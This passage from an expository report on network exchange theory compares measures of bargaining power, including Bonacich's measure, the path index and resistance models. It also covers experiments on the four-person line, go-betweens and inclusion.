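This is a natural extension of Emerson's idea, since it measures how much everyone else would lose if a person were unavailable. It also accounts for the value of each link, which Freeman's centrality measures don't.

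David Willer objected in a 1986 comment that the procedure gives impossible predictions for some networks. Cook, Gillmore and Yamagishi replied the same year in *Point and Line vulnerability as Bases for Predicting the Distribution of Power*. As its title indicates, the reply dealt with vulnerability to the loss of a position (a point) and to the loss of a link (a line). In the line of five, cutting any single link still leaves two 24-point deals possible, so every link scores zero and these scores alone would not identify the strong positions.

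The drop in total points when a person is removed measures how much others need that person, but bargaining power also depends on how much that person needs them. When two people can deal only with each other, removing either one reduces the total by 24 points, as does removing the middle person in a line of three. Yet the pair should split their pool evenly, while the middle person gets 20 points or more.

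One can try to repair this by comparing the scores of the two people making a deal. The pair then comes out equal, at 24 each, and the middle person in the line of three beats either neighbour by 24 to 0. But the repair doesn't work everywhere. Suppose M can deal with X, Y or P, and P can also deal with Q:

X – M – Y, with M – P – Q

Removing M, P or Q reduces the network's total by 24 points, while removing X or Y doesn't reduce it at all. M and P therefore have the same score. But M can play X and Y off against each other and get nearly a whole pool, while P can exchange only with Q. Removing P reduces the total because Q then has no partner, but P would have no partner without Q either, so P should get about half.

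### Bonacich's measure

Phillip Bonacich kept the idea of centrality but changed how one person's score affects another's. In an older measure of his, which had become standard in research on companies that share directors, a person scores highly by having links to others who score highly. That seems right for information, because a well-informed contact has more to tell. But a contact with many options is harder to bargain with, and the best bargaining partner is one who has no one else to trade with.

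Bonacich put both cases into one formula. To get a person's score, one goes through their partners and adds up, for each partner, a fixed amount α plus β times that partner's own score. For all positions at once, this is

c = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

R is a table with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair. I is the identity matrix, 1 is a column of ones, and c is the list of scores. The number α only sets the scale, so it can be 1 here. High-scoring partners raise a person's score if β is positive and lower it if β is negative. If β is zero, the score is the person's number of partners.

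In the line of five, with only the 24-point links, the formula reduces to three equations:

F = 1 + βE

D = 2(1 + βE)

E = 2 + β(D + F)

D is always exactly twice F, so the last equation becomes E = 2 + 3βF. With β = −0.4, putting this into the first equation gives F = 0.2 + 0.48F, and F is therefore 0.38. The others follow:

| Position | β = −0.4 | β = 0 | β = +0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.77 | 2.00 | 6.92 |
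| E | 1.54 | 2.00 | 6.15 |
| F | 0.38 | 1.00 | 3.46 |

A positive β ranks D first, in line with the leaders Leavitt's participants named, and a negative β ranks the Es first, as in the 1983 experiment. Bonacich tied the sign of β to whether a network's connections are positive or negative. Communication networks count as positive because a person can't pass on a message before receiving it. The measure fits both experiments, but a researcher has to know which kind of connection a network has before choosing the sign, because two networks with identical maps can need opposite signs.

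The size of β determines how much distant parts of the network matter. Bonacich's example is a chain of command in which A has one subordinate, B, who has two subordinates. When β is small, B scores highest because B has more direct subordinates. When β is above 0.5, A scores highest because A's orders travel further down the chain. An earlier critic complained that a closely related measure would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president. Bonacich replied that this happens only if one ignores the status of subordinates.

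Outside the laboratory, it is often unclear which value of β to use. Rodan took up the question in *Choosing the 'β' Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure* after reading a manuscript that used the default value without explanation, and found little guidance in the literature. Rodan compared the scores at the two ends of β's range in four well-known data sets. The two sets of scores correlated above 0.98 for social events attended by women in the American South and for international trade, so the sign of β made little difference there. For families in Renaissance Florence, the correlation was only 0.686.

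The difference lies mainly in the shape of the network. In a sparse network with long chains, or with many people who have only one partner, a negative β makes strong and weak positions alternate. Rodan's simplest example begins with four people in a ring, all equally strong. If a fifth person joins who can deal with only one of them, that one becomes strong, the two neighbours become weak, and the person on the far side of the ring becomes strong because both of their neighbours are now weak. When a network has extra links, these effects reach the same person by routes of different lengths and partly cancel out. Nearly all the networks in the bargaining experiments are small and sparse, so the choice of β matters for them.

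*Power in Sharing Networks with a priori Unions* (2025) offers more formal support by deriving a family of network power indices from axioms. The derivation extends to exchange networks, including cases where the coefficients that carry effects from one step to the next are not positive. Such axioms can clarify what a formula assumes, but researchers can't use them to determine which coefficient fits a particular group of bargainers.

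Bonacich also claimed that his measure predicted better than the 1983 researchers had. They expected D and F to be equally weak, but E's average was lower in deals with D than in deals with F, both in the laboratory and in all four simulations. A moderately negative β likewise puts D above F. This supports the measure only weakly, because the averages cover whole runs and the Fs began conceding before D did. D would therefore do better on average even if both ended up equally weak. In the high-pay groups, D was no longer ahead of the Fs in the last block. The formula also ranks D above F in the line of five for a rather trivial reason, which is that both have only Es as partners and D has twice as many. If β falls below −0.5, both scores turn negative and D drops below F.

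### Why the measure fails in the seven-person network

In the seven-person network, D has three partners, each E has two and each F has one, and their scores stay in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1 whatever the value of β. D therefore always ranks first, although D lost badly by the end of the simulation.

This happens because, by coincidence, every position's partners have an average of two partners each, so the formula has nothing to correct. D's partners are three Es with two partners each, an E's partners are D with three and an F with one, and an F's only partner is an E with two. The formula also overstates how difficult a partner D is for an E. It counts the other two Es as alternatives for D, but they are as demanding as the first, so they help D little.

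Bonacich's solution was to let each F add to the neighbouring E's score but not the reverse. This sets the Fs' scores to zero, and the Es now overtake D once β falls below about −0.33. At β = −0.4, after Bonacich's rescaling, the Es score 1.40 and D scores 1.05. Bonacich called the change ad hoc but reasonable, and it does reflect the Fs' lack of any other partner for a large pool. But a researcher who did not already know the result would have no reason to make this change here and not in the line of five, where the original formula works.

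### Adding odd paths and subtracting even ones

Barry Markovsky, David Willer and Travis Patton (1988) proposed a measure based on counting paths in *Power Relations in Exchange Networks*. A path of length one leads to a possible partner, which is good for bargaining. A path of length two leads to someone else that partner could deal with, which is bad. A path of length three leads to someone who might keep that rival busy, which is good again. The graph-theoretic power index therefore adds the odd-length paths and subtracts the even-length ones. In the notation of Zoo of Centralities, a catalogue of network measures, the index for position i is

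GPI(i) = m(i,1) − m(i,2) + m(i,3) − m(i,4) + …

where m(i,k) is the number of non-intersecting paths of length k that start at i. Paths of the same length count separately only if they have nothing in common except their starting point.

In the line of five, E1 has two paths of length one (to F1 and D), one of length two (to E2) and one of length three (to F2), so its index is 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. D has two paths of length one and two of length two, so its index is 0. F1 has one path of each length from one to four, so its index is also 0.

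Like the index, Bonacich's measure with a negative β adds routes of odd length and subtracts those of even length, as can be seen by writing its formula as a long sum. But Bonacich's measure counts every route, including those that turn back on themselves, and gives longer ones less weight, while the index ignores overlapping paths and weights the rest equally.

The index works in the seven-person network because of this last difference. An E has paths to the two other Es, but both go through D, so only one counts. D can close only one deal, so having two other Es to choose from doesn't double the threat to the first E. The E again gets 2 − 1 + 1 = 2, while D gets 3 − 3 = 0.

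The theory also uses these scores to predict who will try to deal with whom. People look for partners with a lower index than their own or, if they have none, for the weakest partners available. A deal requires both sides to want it, so links that only one side wants to use drop out. One then recalculates the index for the remaining network.

In the invented network with M and P, M starts with an index of 2 and everyone else with 1. M is willing to deal with P, but P prefers Q, who is weaker than M. The link between M and P drops out, leaving a line of three and a separate pair. In the line, M keeps an index of 2 while X and Y fall to 0. P and Q each have 1, the value for equal partners. The index distinguishes M from P, which the reduction in maximum flow could not do.

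### The 1988 experiments

Markovsky, Willer and Patton also tested the theory in laboratory networks. The results supported their predictions about who would be strong, and certain unstable networks broke up into smaller, stable ones. Predicting these breakups is a more demanding test than ranking positions. A person may be strong for many reasons, but predicting a breakup also requires identifying which available links people will not use.

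Some of the networks contained overlapping areas in which people bargained independently of each other. According to the theory, this happens when someone between two areas can close as many deals in a round as they have partners, so a deal on one side doesn't prevent a deal on the other. The deal limit, which is the number of deals a person may close in a round, affects power even when the network's connections stay the same. The 1988 theory includes this limit when calculating its index, whereas Bonacich's formula can reflect it only through the choice of β.

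Lovaglia and colleagues also say the index should apply only when all pools are the same size and people respond to offers and missed deals in much the same way as the bargainers in the 1983 simulation. Agreement between the index and a simulation therefore mainly shows that the path counting follows from these assumptions, and the independent evidence comes from experiments with people.

### Comparing the measures

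The line of seven makes a useful third comparison, since its middle person should be strong again. The table leaves out the two invented cases and uses β = −0.4 for Bonacich's measure, without the later repair:

| Network | Position | Points lost if removed | Bonacich's measure | Path index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of five | D (middle) | 0 | 0.77 | 0 |
| | E | 16 | 1.54 | 2 |
| | F (end) | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
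| Seven-person network with three arms | D (middle) | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |
| | E | 16 | 1.11 | 2 |
| | F (end) | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Line of seven | Middle | 24 | 1.28 | 2 |
| | Next to the middle | 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| | Next to the end | 24 | 1.48 | 2 |
| | End | 0 | 0.41 | 0 |

(The losses in the line of seven are larger than the others because that network has no 8-point link between its ends.)

All three measures correctly identify the strong people in both lines. They classify the middle person as weak in the line of five and strong in the line of seven, which no ranking by closeness or betweenness can reproduce. In the network with three arms, the path index and the reduction in maximum flow predict power correctly, but Bonacich's measure does not.

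In the line of seven, Bonacich's measure ranks the middle person slightly below the people next to the ends. This is one advantage of the measure, because the middle person has a small risk of missing out and the people next to the ends have none. The other two measures treat these positions as equally strong.

The reduction in maximum flow is the only one of the three measures that uses the value of each pool, so it is the most natural choice when some deals are worth much more than others. For equal pools, the path index has the better record in these networks, and it doesn't require choosing a value for β. But no one noticed until 1995 that the index could not classify a certain network of only five positions, and it has trouble with networks where advantages are small.

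These scores predict which position should get more points, but not how many. An index of 2 against 0 indicates that an E should get more than D, but it is equally consistent with the 17.19 points that the Es got in the high-pay groups, the 20 points in the theoretical limit and the 23 points found in some experiments on the line of three. To predict the split, a theory must also explain how two people with unequal prospects reach an agreement.

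## The four-person line: small advantages and rival predictions

The path index cannot separate the positions in a line of four people:

B1 – A1 – A2 – B2

With equal pools and one deal per person in each round, everyone has an index of 1. The reduction in maximum flow is also the same for all four people, because removing any one of them lowers the most the network can earn by 24 points. Yet in experiments the inner people, the As, get slightly more than half of the pools they share with the outer people, the Bs.

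When β is −0.4, Bonacich's measure ranks the As first, at 1.29 against 0.48 for the end positions, but like the other scores, it doesn't predict how many points the As get.

### Who misses out

If A1 and A2 make a deal, B1 and B2 have nobody left to deal with. After any other deal, the remaining two can still deal with each other. So the As can always find a partner, but the Bs sometimes can't.

To put a number on this risk, researchers usually assume that people have no preference among their partners, as Emanuelson (2005), in *Improving the Precision and Parsimony of Network Exchange Theory*, explains. Each A then turns to the neighbouring B half the time and to the other A half the time, while the Bs always turn to their only partner. This gives four equally likely cases:

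- Both As turn outwards, and both outer pairs make a deal.
- A1 turns outwards and A2 inwards. A1 deals with B1, and A2 then deals with B2.
- A2 turns outwards and A1 inwards, with the same result.
- Both As turn inwards and deal with each other, and both Bs get nothing.

A B therefore has a 0.75 chance of a deal, and an A is certain of one.

The assumption behind this figure is doubtful, because an A who can get 13 or 14 points from a B has little reason to be equally interested in splitting a pool evenly with the other A. In Skvoretz and Lovaglia's model, which did well at predicting first deals in the line of five, people favour partners who have few other options. Each A would turn to the neighbouring B two times out of three, by the formula that Borch and Girard give for this model. The As would then choose each other only one time in nine, and a B's chance of a deal would rise to about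 0.89.

In *The seeds of weak power*, Markovsky, Skvoretz and colleagues (1993) extended network exchange theory to cases like this one, and their experiments supported the weak-power effects they had predicted. Emanuelson uses later, stricter definitions of the network types. A strong-power network consists only of people who are sure of a deal and partners who can deal with nobody else, and at least one of those partners must miss out every round. In an equal-power network, everyone has the same chance of a deal. All other networks are weak-power networks.

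In the line of three, someone must miss out in each round and so has a reason to bid more in the next, but in the line of four, everyone can get a deal in the same round. If both outer pairs deal every time, the Bs are never left out, and they can react only to the knowledge that the As could deal with each other.

"Weak" describes the type of network, not the size of the advantages in it. Borch and Girard count the line of seven as weak-power, yet the people next to its ends averaged 16.4 points in the first deals of a round. In their line of six, which is also weak-power under the definition, people in the same position averaged only 12.4, probably because six people can all pair off, while a line of seven always leaves somebody out. These averages come from 12 and 10 observations, but the gap is large.

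### What the core leaves open

The core, a standard tool in game theory for ruling out implausible splits, is the set of outcomes that no group of people could improve on by dealing among themselves. Whitmeyer (1997), in *Applying General Equilibrium Analysis & Game Theory to Exchange Networks*, gives the conditions for the line of four. Each outer pair must divide all 24 of its points, and the two As must have at least 24 points between them, since otherwise they would drop the Bs and do better by trading with each other.

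Even splits meet these conditions, as do splits of 16 to 8 in favour of the As. An outcome in which A1 gets all 24 points from B1 while A2 gives all 24 to B2 also meets them, because the As still have 24 points between them. Under these conditions, anyone in the line can end up with anything from 0 to 24 points.

The core gives a much more definite prediction for the three-person line. Bienenstock and Bonacich, who applied it to exchange networks in 1992, found that the middle person must get all 24 points, because the outer people would otherwise keep outbidding each other. Laboratory results are close to this, so the core works well where power is strong but is almost no help where power is weak.

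Whitmeyer doubted even the result for the line of three. When people play many rounds, the two outer people could take turns sitting out, so that the middle person never has more than one bidder. On this view, the core of the three-person line is also wide, and the outcome depends partly on people's strategies. But this pattern is fragile, because each outer person could gain by bidding when it was their turn to sit out, and the outer people in the experiments have no binding agreement to take turns. The middle person's large share suggests that they seldom manage it. In the line of four, it is harder to dispute Whitmeyer's broader point that the network alone permits almost any split, and that a theory needs some further assumption about how people bargain.

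### Equal dependence: 16 points

Cook and Yamagishi quantified Emerson's idea of dependence in 1992. Their theory, which Neuhofer and colleagues call equi-dependence theory, assumes that two people settle on the split at which both would lose equally if the deal fell through.

Suppose each A gets x points from the neighbouring B, who keeps 24 − x. If A1 leaves B1, A1 has to win A2 away from B2. That takes an offer of at least x points, which leaves A1 with 24 − x. A1 therefore loses x − (24 − x) by leaving. B1 has nobody else to turn to and loses the whole 24 − x. Setting the two losses equal gives

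x − (24 − x) = 24 − x

and x is 16. In *The Power-Dependence Solution to Five Exchange Networks* (2011), Bonacich works through the same case. An A who leaves ends up with 8 points instead of 16, and the abandoned B ends up with nothing instead of 8, so both are 8 points worse off.

The economist Rochford had proposed an equivalent solution in 1984 for markets in which buyers and sellers pair off. Computer scientists later took it up as "balanced outcomes", and Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos worked out in 2008 how to compute them. *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks* (2009) gives the usual definition, which has two conditions. The first is that no two linked people could both do better by dealing with each other instead of their present partners. The second is that each pair divides its pool by John Nash's bargaining solution, in which each person gets what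 they could have got elsewhere plus half of whatever remains. An A could get 8 points elsewhere and a B nothing, which leaves 16 of the 24 points to split, so the A gets 8 + 8 = 16.

*Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (2010) gives examples of networks with several balanced outcomes and networks with none. A triangle with equal pools has no balanced outcome, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the other two a better deal.

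The theory's weak point is the claim that A1 could get 8 points elsewhere. Rong and Tang (2026), in *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks*, argue that B1 shouldn't believe it. Once A1 and B1 have broken off for good, A1, A2 and B2 form a line of three with A2 in the middle. A1 and B2 then have to outbid each other for A2, who can take the entire pool. A1's alternative is therefore zero, the same as B1's, and the two should split their pool evenly. Rong and Tang prove that, in networks with equal pools, the even split holds for any pair who deal with each other in every arrangement that produces the most points in total. Both outer pairs in the line of four meet that condition.

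The objection is persuasive if walking away is final, but in the laboratory it usually isn't. An A can hold offers from both neighbours at once and go back to the B at any time before the round ends or somebody closes a deal. So A1 can use A2 as a threat without setting off the bidding war that would follow a real break. How much the threat is worth then depends on what people believe and can't be worked out by arithmetic.

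### Resistance: 13.5 points

Lovaglia, Skvoretz and colleagues (1995), in *Negotiated exchanges in social networks*, started from the risk of missing out. They extended network exchange theory, which until then had mostly ranked positions, to predict exact profits. In the simplest version of their model, GPI-R, people compare an offer with the best they could hope for and with what they expect to have without the deal. Their resistance to getting P points is

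resistance = (best hope − P) / (P − fallback)

A person's resistance to an offer is high when the offer is far below their best hope and barely above their fallback. Two people agree at the split where their resistances are equal.

The model ties both reference points to l, a person's chance of getting a deal in a round. With a pool of 24, the fallback is 12 × l, and the best hope is 12 points more than that. An A, who is certain of a deal, has a fallback of 12 and a best hope of 24. A B, whose chance is 0.75, has 9 and 21. If A gets x and B gets 24 − x, equal resistance means that

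(24 − x) / (x − 12) = (x − 3) / (15 − x)

and x is 13.5.

A fallback of 9 points for a B makes more sense as an expectation formed over many rounds than as the payoff from missing a deal in one round. A B has no other partner and gets nothing if the A deals elsewhere, but someone who gets half a pool in three rounds out of four averages 9 points per round.

Emanuelson notes that the equation simplifies. A's share is half of the pool plus half of the difference between the two fallbacks:

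x = (24 + 12 − 9) / 2 = 13.5

Cook and Yamagishi's equal-dependence theory and GPI-R both use Nash's rule to predict how two people divide a pool once both know what they would otherwise have. The theories differ in the values they give those alternatives. Equal dependence puts them at 8 and 0 points, a difference of 8, while GPI-R puts them at 12 and 9, a difference of 3.

For someone who never misses out, the formula simplifies further to 12 points plus 6 times the partner's risk of missing out. Even a partner who almost never got a deal would therefore give up no more than 18 points. In the line of three, where each outer person has a risk of one half, the model would predict 15 points for the middle person, far below the actual result. The model is therefore used only for weak-power networks. Its prediction for the line of four also depends on a doubtful assumption about whom people approach.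 If a B's chance of a deal is 0.89 instead of 0.75, an A should get only 12.7 points.

Lovaglia and colleagues also proposed a version called GPI-RD, which brings centrality back in through the number of links. They reasoned that people can't fully work out what their place in a network implies, so people pay attention to something they can easily see. The model multiplies each person's fallback by their share of the pair's links. An A has two of the three links in an A–B pair and a B has one, so A's fallback drops to 8 and B's to 3, and A's predicted share rises to 14.5. Lovaglia and Willer suggested a third version in 1999, after GPI-R had predicted too small a share for well-placed people in the early data. It squares the chance of getting a deal, which lowers B's original fallback to 6.75 and raises A's predicted share to about 14.6.

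### What the inner people got

Emanuelson, then a graduate student at the University of South Carolina, tested these three versions with published and unpublished data from the university's laboratory. Participants could see the whole network. The data for the line of four came from eight sessions of four periods each. Each period lasted four rounds, and then everyone moved to a new position. Emanuelson averaged the last three rounds of each period.

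The As got an average of 13.58 points in their deals with the Bs. The table compares this with the predictions:

| Theory | A's alternative | B's alternative | A's predicted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rong and Tang | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| GPI-R | 12 | 9 | 13.5 |
| GPI-RD | 8 | 3 | 14.5 |
| GPI-R with squared chances | 12 | 6.75 | 14.6 |
| Equal dependence | 8 | 0 | 16 |

GPI-R's prediction differs from the observed mean by less than a tenth of a point. Emanuelson found that the other two resistance models differ significantly from the result. With 32 averages and a standard deviation of 1.8, an even split (12) lies about five standard errors below the observed mean, and the equal-dependence prediction (16) lies almost eight above it. These figures somewhat overstate the certainty because the same people contributed to several of the averages, but it would take a large correction to make either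 value plausible.

The standard deviation is larger than the advantage. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the As did no better than an even split in about one period out of five. Individual differences can easily outweigh an advantage this small. Markovsky and colleagues found in 1993 that people's experience of negotiating affected the results as predicted, and the South Carolina researchers later ran the line of four with experienced people at the ends and inexperienced ones in the middle. Skvoretz prints the first few offers from one of these sessions. Within four seconds, the two outer people had asked for 16 and 15 points, both more than half of the pool. An inner person answered by asking for 22 and then 23, and the outer person came down to 14. The opening demands were all well above the 13.5 points at which such bargaining tends to end.

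In Borch and Girard's data on the line of four, the As had a moderate advantage while a B could still miss out, and almost none afterwards. The As averaged 14.1 points if they closed the first deal. Once one outer pair had dealt, the remaining A and B had only each other, and the A got 12.5. If each round has one deal of each kind, these average to 13.3 points, a small overall advantage that is close to both Emanuelson's result and the GPI-R prediction.

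The advantage also doesn't seem to grow. In the 1983 experiment with the line of five, the Es kept gaining over many rounds. Emanuelson compared early and late periods in the line of four and found averages of 13.65 and 13.50, a difference well within chance. These data don't suggest that people would reach 16 points with more practice. That matters for the theory of equal dependence, because mathematicians have described gradual bargaining processes that settle at balanced outcomes. Still, four rounds are a short time to learn what a position is worth, and Emanuelson compared the higher of two early averages with the lower of two late ones, which could hide a modest rise.

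### Which theory predicts best

For years, which theory predicted best depended a good deal on who ran the test. Yamagishi and Cook reported in 1993 that people in strong positions gained more, as equal dependence predicts, but rival theories predicted the same. Skvoretz and Willer's *Exclusion and Power*, published that year, compared four theories: equal dependence, the core, Friedkin's expected value theory and their own resistance theory, which predicted best. In 1995, Lovaglia and colleagues tested the same four alongside two new models of their own and found that one of the new models, GPI-RD, was the most accurate.

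More data overturned that last result. Emanuelson used eight networks, five of them new, and measured each model's error against the observed averages, giving more weight to pairs expected to deal more often. The error was 0.49 points for GPI-R, 1.11 for GPI-RD and 1.19 for the version with squared chances. Predicting an even split for all 12 kinds of deal in the study would have given an error of about 1.6 points on a simple average. GPI-R is clearly more accurate than the even split, but the other two improve on the even split by only about half a point.

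GPI-R's predictions were still significantly off for 4 of the 12 kinds of deal. Its worst error was for a network where the two inner people could each make two deals per round. They got 15.29 points from the outer people, but the model predicted 13.3. If the inner people deal with each other first, each has one deal left and several outer people who want it, so the network breaks into two strong-power networks. GPI-R can't predict this effect because it leaves out the order of deals.

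In 2008 Willer and Emanuelson compared ten theories, the largest test of this kind. According to Neuhofer and colleagues, GPI-R came first and equal dependence ninth. Willer had helped to develop GPI-R, and the comparison relied largely on the same South Carolina data as Emanuelson's, so it gives GPI-R less independent support than the number of theories suggests. It is somewhat reassuring that Emanuelson rejected GPI-RD, which researchers from the same group had favoured. Peter Burke, who had a competing theory, also found in 1997 that GPI-R predicted better than GPI-RD, missing by an average of 1.6 points compared with 2.1 for GPI-RD.

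Equal dependence, in ninth place, correctly puts the As ahead of the Bs but exaggerates their lead. GPI-R is hard to apply to large networks because calculating everyone's chance of a deal means working through every possible order of deals. When Emanuelson was writing, programs could do this only for networks of up to about 15 positions, so a test on much larger networks needs another theory, such as balanced outcomes.

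### What more links are worth

The As in the line of four have more links than the Bs, as well as higher closeness and betweenness. Centrality therefore correctly identifies who has the advantage, as it does in the line of three, but it can't distinguish an advantage of a point or two from an overwhelming one. An A in the line of four has a betweenness of 2 and gets 13.58 points, while the middle person in the line of three has a betweenness of 1 and commonly gets 20 or more.

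Three of Emanuelson's four-person networks can be used to compare the number of links with the partner's risk of missing out. They are the line, a square with one diagonal, and a triangle with a fourth person attached to one corner. In the square, the two people joined by the diagonal have three links each. For the triangle, the figures concern deals between the fourth person and the person at the corner they are attached to. The risks follow from the GPI-R predictions.

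| Network | Links of the better-placed person | Partner's risk of missing out | GPI-R | GPI-RD | Observed points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of four | 2 | 25% | 13.5 | 14.5 | 13.58 |
| Square with a diagonal | 3 | 15% | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.80 |
| Triangle with a fourth person | 3 | 40% | 14.4 | 15.6 | 14.41 |

People get more points when their partners are at greater risk of being left without an exchange. The people on the diagonal have one more link than the As in the line but get fewer points, because their partners have two links each and are harder to exclude.

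Emanuelson also compared people within the same network who were both certain of a deal but had different shares of the links in their pairs. The cleanest comparison comes from a six-person network in which GPI-R predicts 12.6 points for both people, while GPI-RD predicts 12.3 for one and 13.5 for the other. They got 12.71 and 12.82. In another network, the person with three links got significantly more than the person with two (13.72 against 12.91), but their partners' risks also differed, and GPI-R predicts a wider gap from that difference alone (14.3 against 13.2). The third comparison showed no significant difference.

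Borch and Girard therefore rate someone with two links to people who can be left without an exchange above someone with three links to people who can't. The economist Mihai Manea also presents a network in which the position with the most links is weak.

Links between other people matter too, as in Emerson's example of the three children. If B1 and B2 could deal with each other, each A would still have two links but would lose its advantage.

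## Go-betweens and centres that need every partner

In the negatively connected line of five, D did badly because each E could deal with an F instead, and neither E needed D to reach the other E. Cook and her colleagues predicted in 1983 that power would shift to D if the connections in the same line were positive, so that goods had to pass through D.

Suppose F1 and E1 have only grain, E2 and F2 have only salt, and all five people want some of each. E1 can no longer use F1 as a substitute for D, because F1 can offer only more grain. All the salt that reaches the left half of the line comes through D, as does all the grain that reaches the right half. The Es are go-betweens too, but each passes goods on to only one person.

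Yamagishi, Gillmore and Cook tested positive, negative and mixed connections in *Network Connections and the Distribution of Power in Exchange Networks* (1988). Their results supported the prediction that central positions gain power when connections are positive. The same network shape can therefore strengthen or weaken central positions, depending on what people need from each other.

Bonacich's measure also ranks D first in the line of five when β is positive. In that case, β can be read as the chance that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact, and a person's score is the expected number of messages they set off, directly and indirectly. This score measures reach but doesn't show how much D could charge for passing something on. D depends on the Es as well, since they are D's only suppliers of grain and salt.

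In a mixed network, some of a person's partners are substitutes for each other and some are complements. Yamaguchi (1999), in *Power in Mixed Exchange Networks*, used a mathematical model and 15 small dating networks to work out who has power in these networks. The grocer from the start of this report becomes a mixed case if there are two farmers and only one household. Suppose the grocer needs one crate of apples to make a sale worth 24 points in total. The grocer has power over the farmers, who will underbid each other until the apples cost almost nothing. But the grocer has no advantage over the household, which cannot be replaced, so those two have to divide nearly all of the 24 points between them.

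### Being on every route

With only one farmer, the grocer has no obvious advantage. The grocer is the only route between the farmer and the household, but any of the three can block the sale by refusing. A go-between's position gives them an advantage only if they are harder to replace than the people on either side, they serve several pairs at once, or the rules let them name the price.

Economists call a go-between critical for two traders if every path between them runs through that go-between. A go-between can have high betweenness without being critical, because betweenness counts only shortest paths and gives partial credit for ties. For example, six shops might trade with each other through two wholesalers, A and B, each of which deals with all six, while a farm can reach the others only through one of the shops, S. By Freeman's formula, A has a betweenness of 10 and S has about 7.2.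 Yet if A raises its fee, every pair of traders can switch to B, whereas the farm can't avoid S. S's advantage covers only the farm's trade, though.

Sanjeev Goyal and Fernando Vega-Redondo built this distinction into a 2007 model of how people choose their links. They assumed that two traders share the gains from their trade equally with all the go-betweens who are critical for them, and that go-betweens whom the traders could bypass get nothing. To see what this implies, suppose that every pair in the line of five has a trade worth 24 points. Neighbours get 12 each. An E and the F on the far side of D need two go-betweens, so each of the four people involved gets 6. Adding up all ten pairs gives the first three columns below:

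| Position | From own trades | As go-between | Total in the line | Total if the ends have a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (middle) | 40.0 | 24.8 | 64.8 | 48 |
| E | 38.0 | 18.8 | 56.8 | 48 |
| F (end) | 30.8 | 0 | 30.8 | 48 |

D now earns the most and the Fs the least, as centrality predicts. But if the two Fs form a full link with each other, the line becomes a ring, and every pair that needs a go-between can use either of two routes. Nobody is critical any more, so nobody can charge a fee and everyone earns 48, even though everyone in the ring has a betweenness of 1.

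D loses 16.8 points if the link forms, and each F gains 17.2. The Fs therefore have a strong reason to form it if it is cheap, and D has a reason to prevent it. Goyal and Vega-Redondo found that both stars and rings can last when people choose their own links, but a network that links everyone to everyone else never does, presumably because people don't want to pay for links they can do without.

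### Experiments with posted prices

Equal sharing is only an assumption about what a critical go-between would get. *Trading in Networks* (Choi, Galeotti and Goyal, 2017) instead lets go-betweens set their own prices, in a model and in experiments on simple networks of up to ten people. The go-betweens post their prices at the same time, and the trade takes the cheapest route if the prices along it add up to no more than the trade is worth.

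Suppose a trade is worth 100 points. A go-between on the only route can ask for all 100. If there are two routes with one go-between on each, either go-between can win the trade by asking for slightly less than the other, so their prices should fall towards zero.

The theory is less definite when each of the two routes has two go-betweens. Suppose the pair on the first route ask for 50 points each, while the pair on the second ask for 100 each. Nobody can gain by changing their own price. Someone on the first route would lose the trade by asking for more and earn less by asking for less. If someone on the second route asked for only 1 point, that route would still be too expensive, because their neighbour is asking for 100. The first pair therefore take the whole value of the trade, even though the traders have another route. Prices near zero are also consistent with the theory, so only an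 experiment can show which outcome is more likely.

In the experiments, go-betweens took most of the gains if the network contained critical positions, but not otherwise. This is good evidence that the difference between being on every route and being on many routes matters to real people. Choi and colleagues point to criticality as an organising principle for understanding prices, efficiency and the division of gains. In all the networks, go-betweens also kept their prices low enough for nearly every possible trade to take place. Higher prices could have prevented trades, because two critical go-betweens who each ask for 60 points will lose a trade worth 100.

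The size of the critical go-betweens' share is harder to interpret, because only go-betweens set prices in this design, so a buyer and seller can't hold out for better terms. If the buyer made the only offer instead, the same reasoning would give the buyer nearly everything. Where all three can haggle, a critical go-between would probably get less than in these experiments, unless the traders have competitors.

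A critical position is also worth less when there is another one further along the same route. Suppose the value of a trade is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the go-betweens don't know it when they post their prices. A single critical go-between does best by asking for 50. Half of all trades go through, and the go-between earns an average of 25 points per possible trade. Two in a row should each ask for about 33. Only a third of trades are worth the combined price of 67, and the two earn about 11 each, or 22 together. If they merged and charged 50, they would earn more and more trades would take place. Economists call this problem double marginalization.

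A later experiment, *Trading in Complex Networks*, compared two networks of 26 people with the same average number of links. One had random links. The other was a small-world network, in which most links are local and a few are long shortcuts. Prices were higher in the small-world network than in the random one, and trade was significantly less efficient. The earlier evidence had implied prices close to zero in both, because neither network contained a critical position.

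Longer routes may explain this. Small-world networks tend to have longer routes than random networks with the same number of links, so more people add a charge to each trade. One person's price cut is also less likely to make a long route the cheapest, as in the example with two go-betweens on each route. If so, an alternative route fully protects traders only if the people along it can lower their prices together, or if it is short enough for one person's price cut to make it the cheapest.

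Position in these larger networks had little effect on the price people asked for. Go-betweens on the cheapest route raised their prices, and those who had missed out lowered them. The simulated bargainers of 1983 followed much the same rules. The weak effect of position is further evidence against treating betweenness as bargaining power, but it concerns prices, not total earnings. Someone on many routes might still earn more by handling more trades at the same price, just as the Es in the line of five could earn more than others by missing fewer rounds.

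### When the centre needs every partner

Critical go-betweens are strong because other people can't complete a trade without them. The centre of a star can be weak for the same reason, when it can't benefit without all of its partners. Emanuelson (2013), in *An Elementary Theory of Social Structure*, gives the example of a film director who must hire three particular actors. If one refuses, there is no film, and the agreements with the other two are worthless. Willer's group uses the term "inclusion" for cases where a person must deal with two or more others before benefiting from any of the deals.

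A centre, A, has two partners, B1 and B2. A shares a separate pool of 24 points with each, but keeps nothing unless both deals succeed. If A and B1 consider only their own deal, they split the pool evenly because neither has an alternative. A then negotiates with B2. If those talks fail, A loses its 12 points from the first deal as well as whatever it could have got from B2, while B2 loses only its own share and can therefore hold out for more.

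The resistance equation from the previous section gives a figure for this. Both sides hope for all 24 points, B2's fallback is 0 and A's fallback is −12. If A gets x points, equal resistance means that

(24 − x) / (x + 12) = x / (24 − x)

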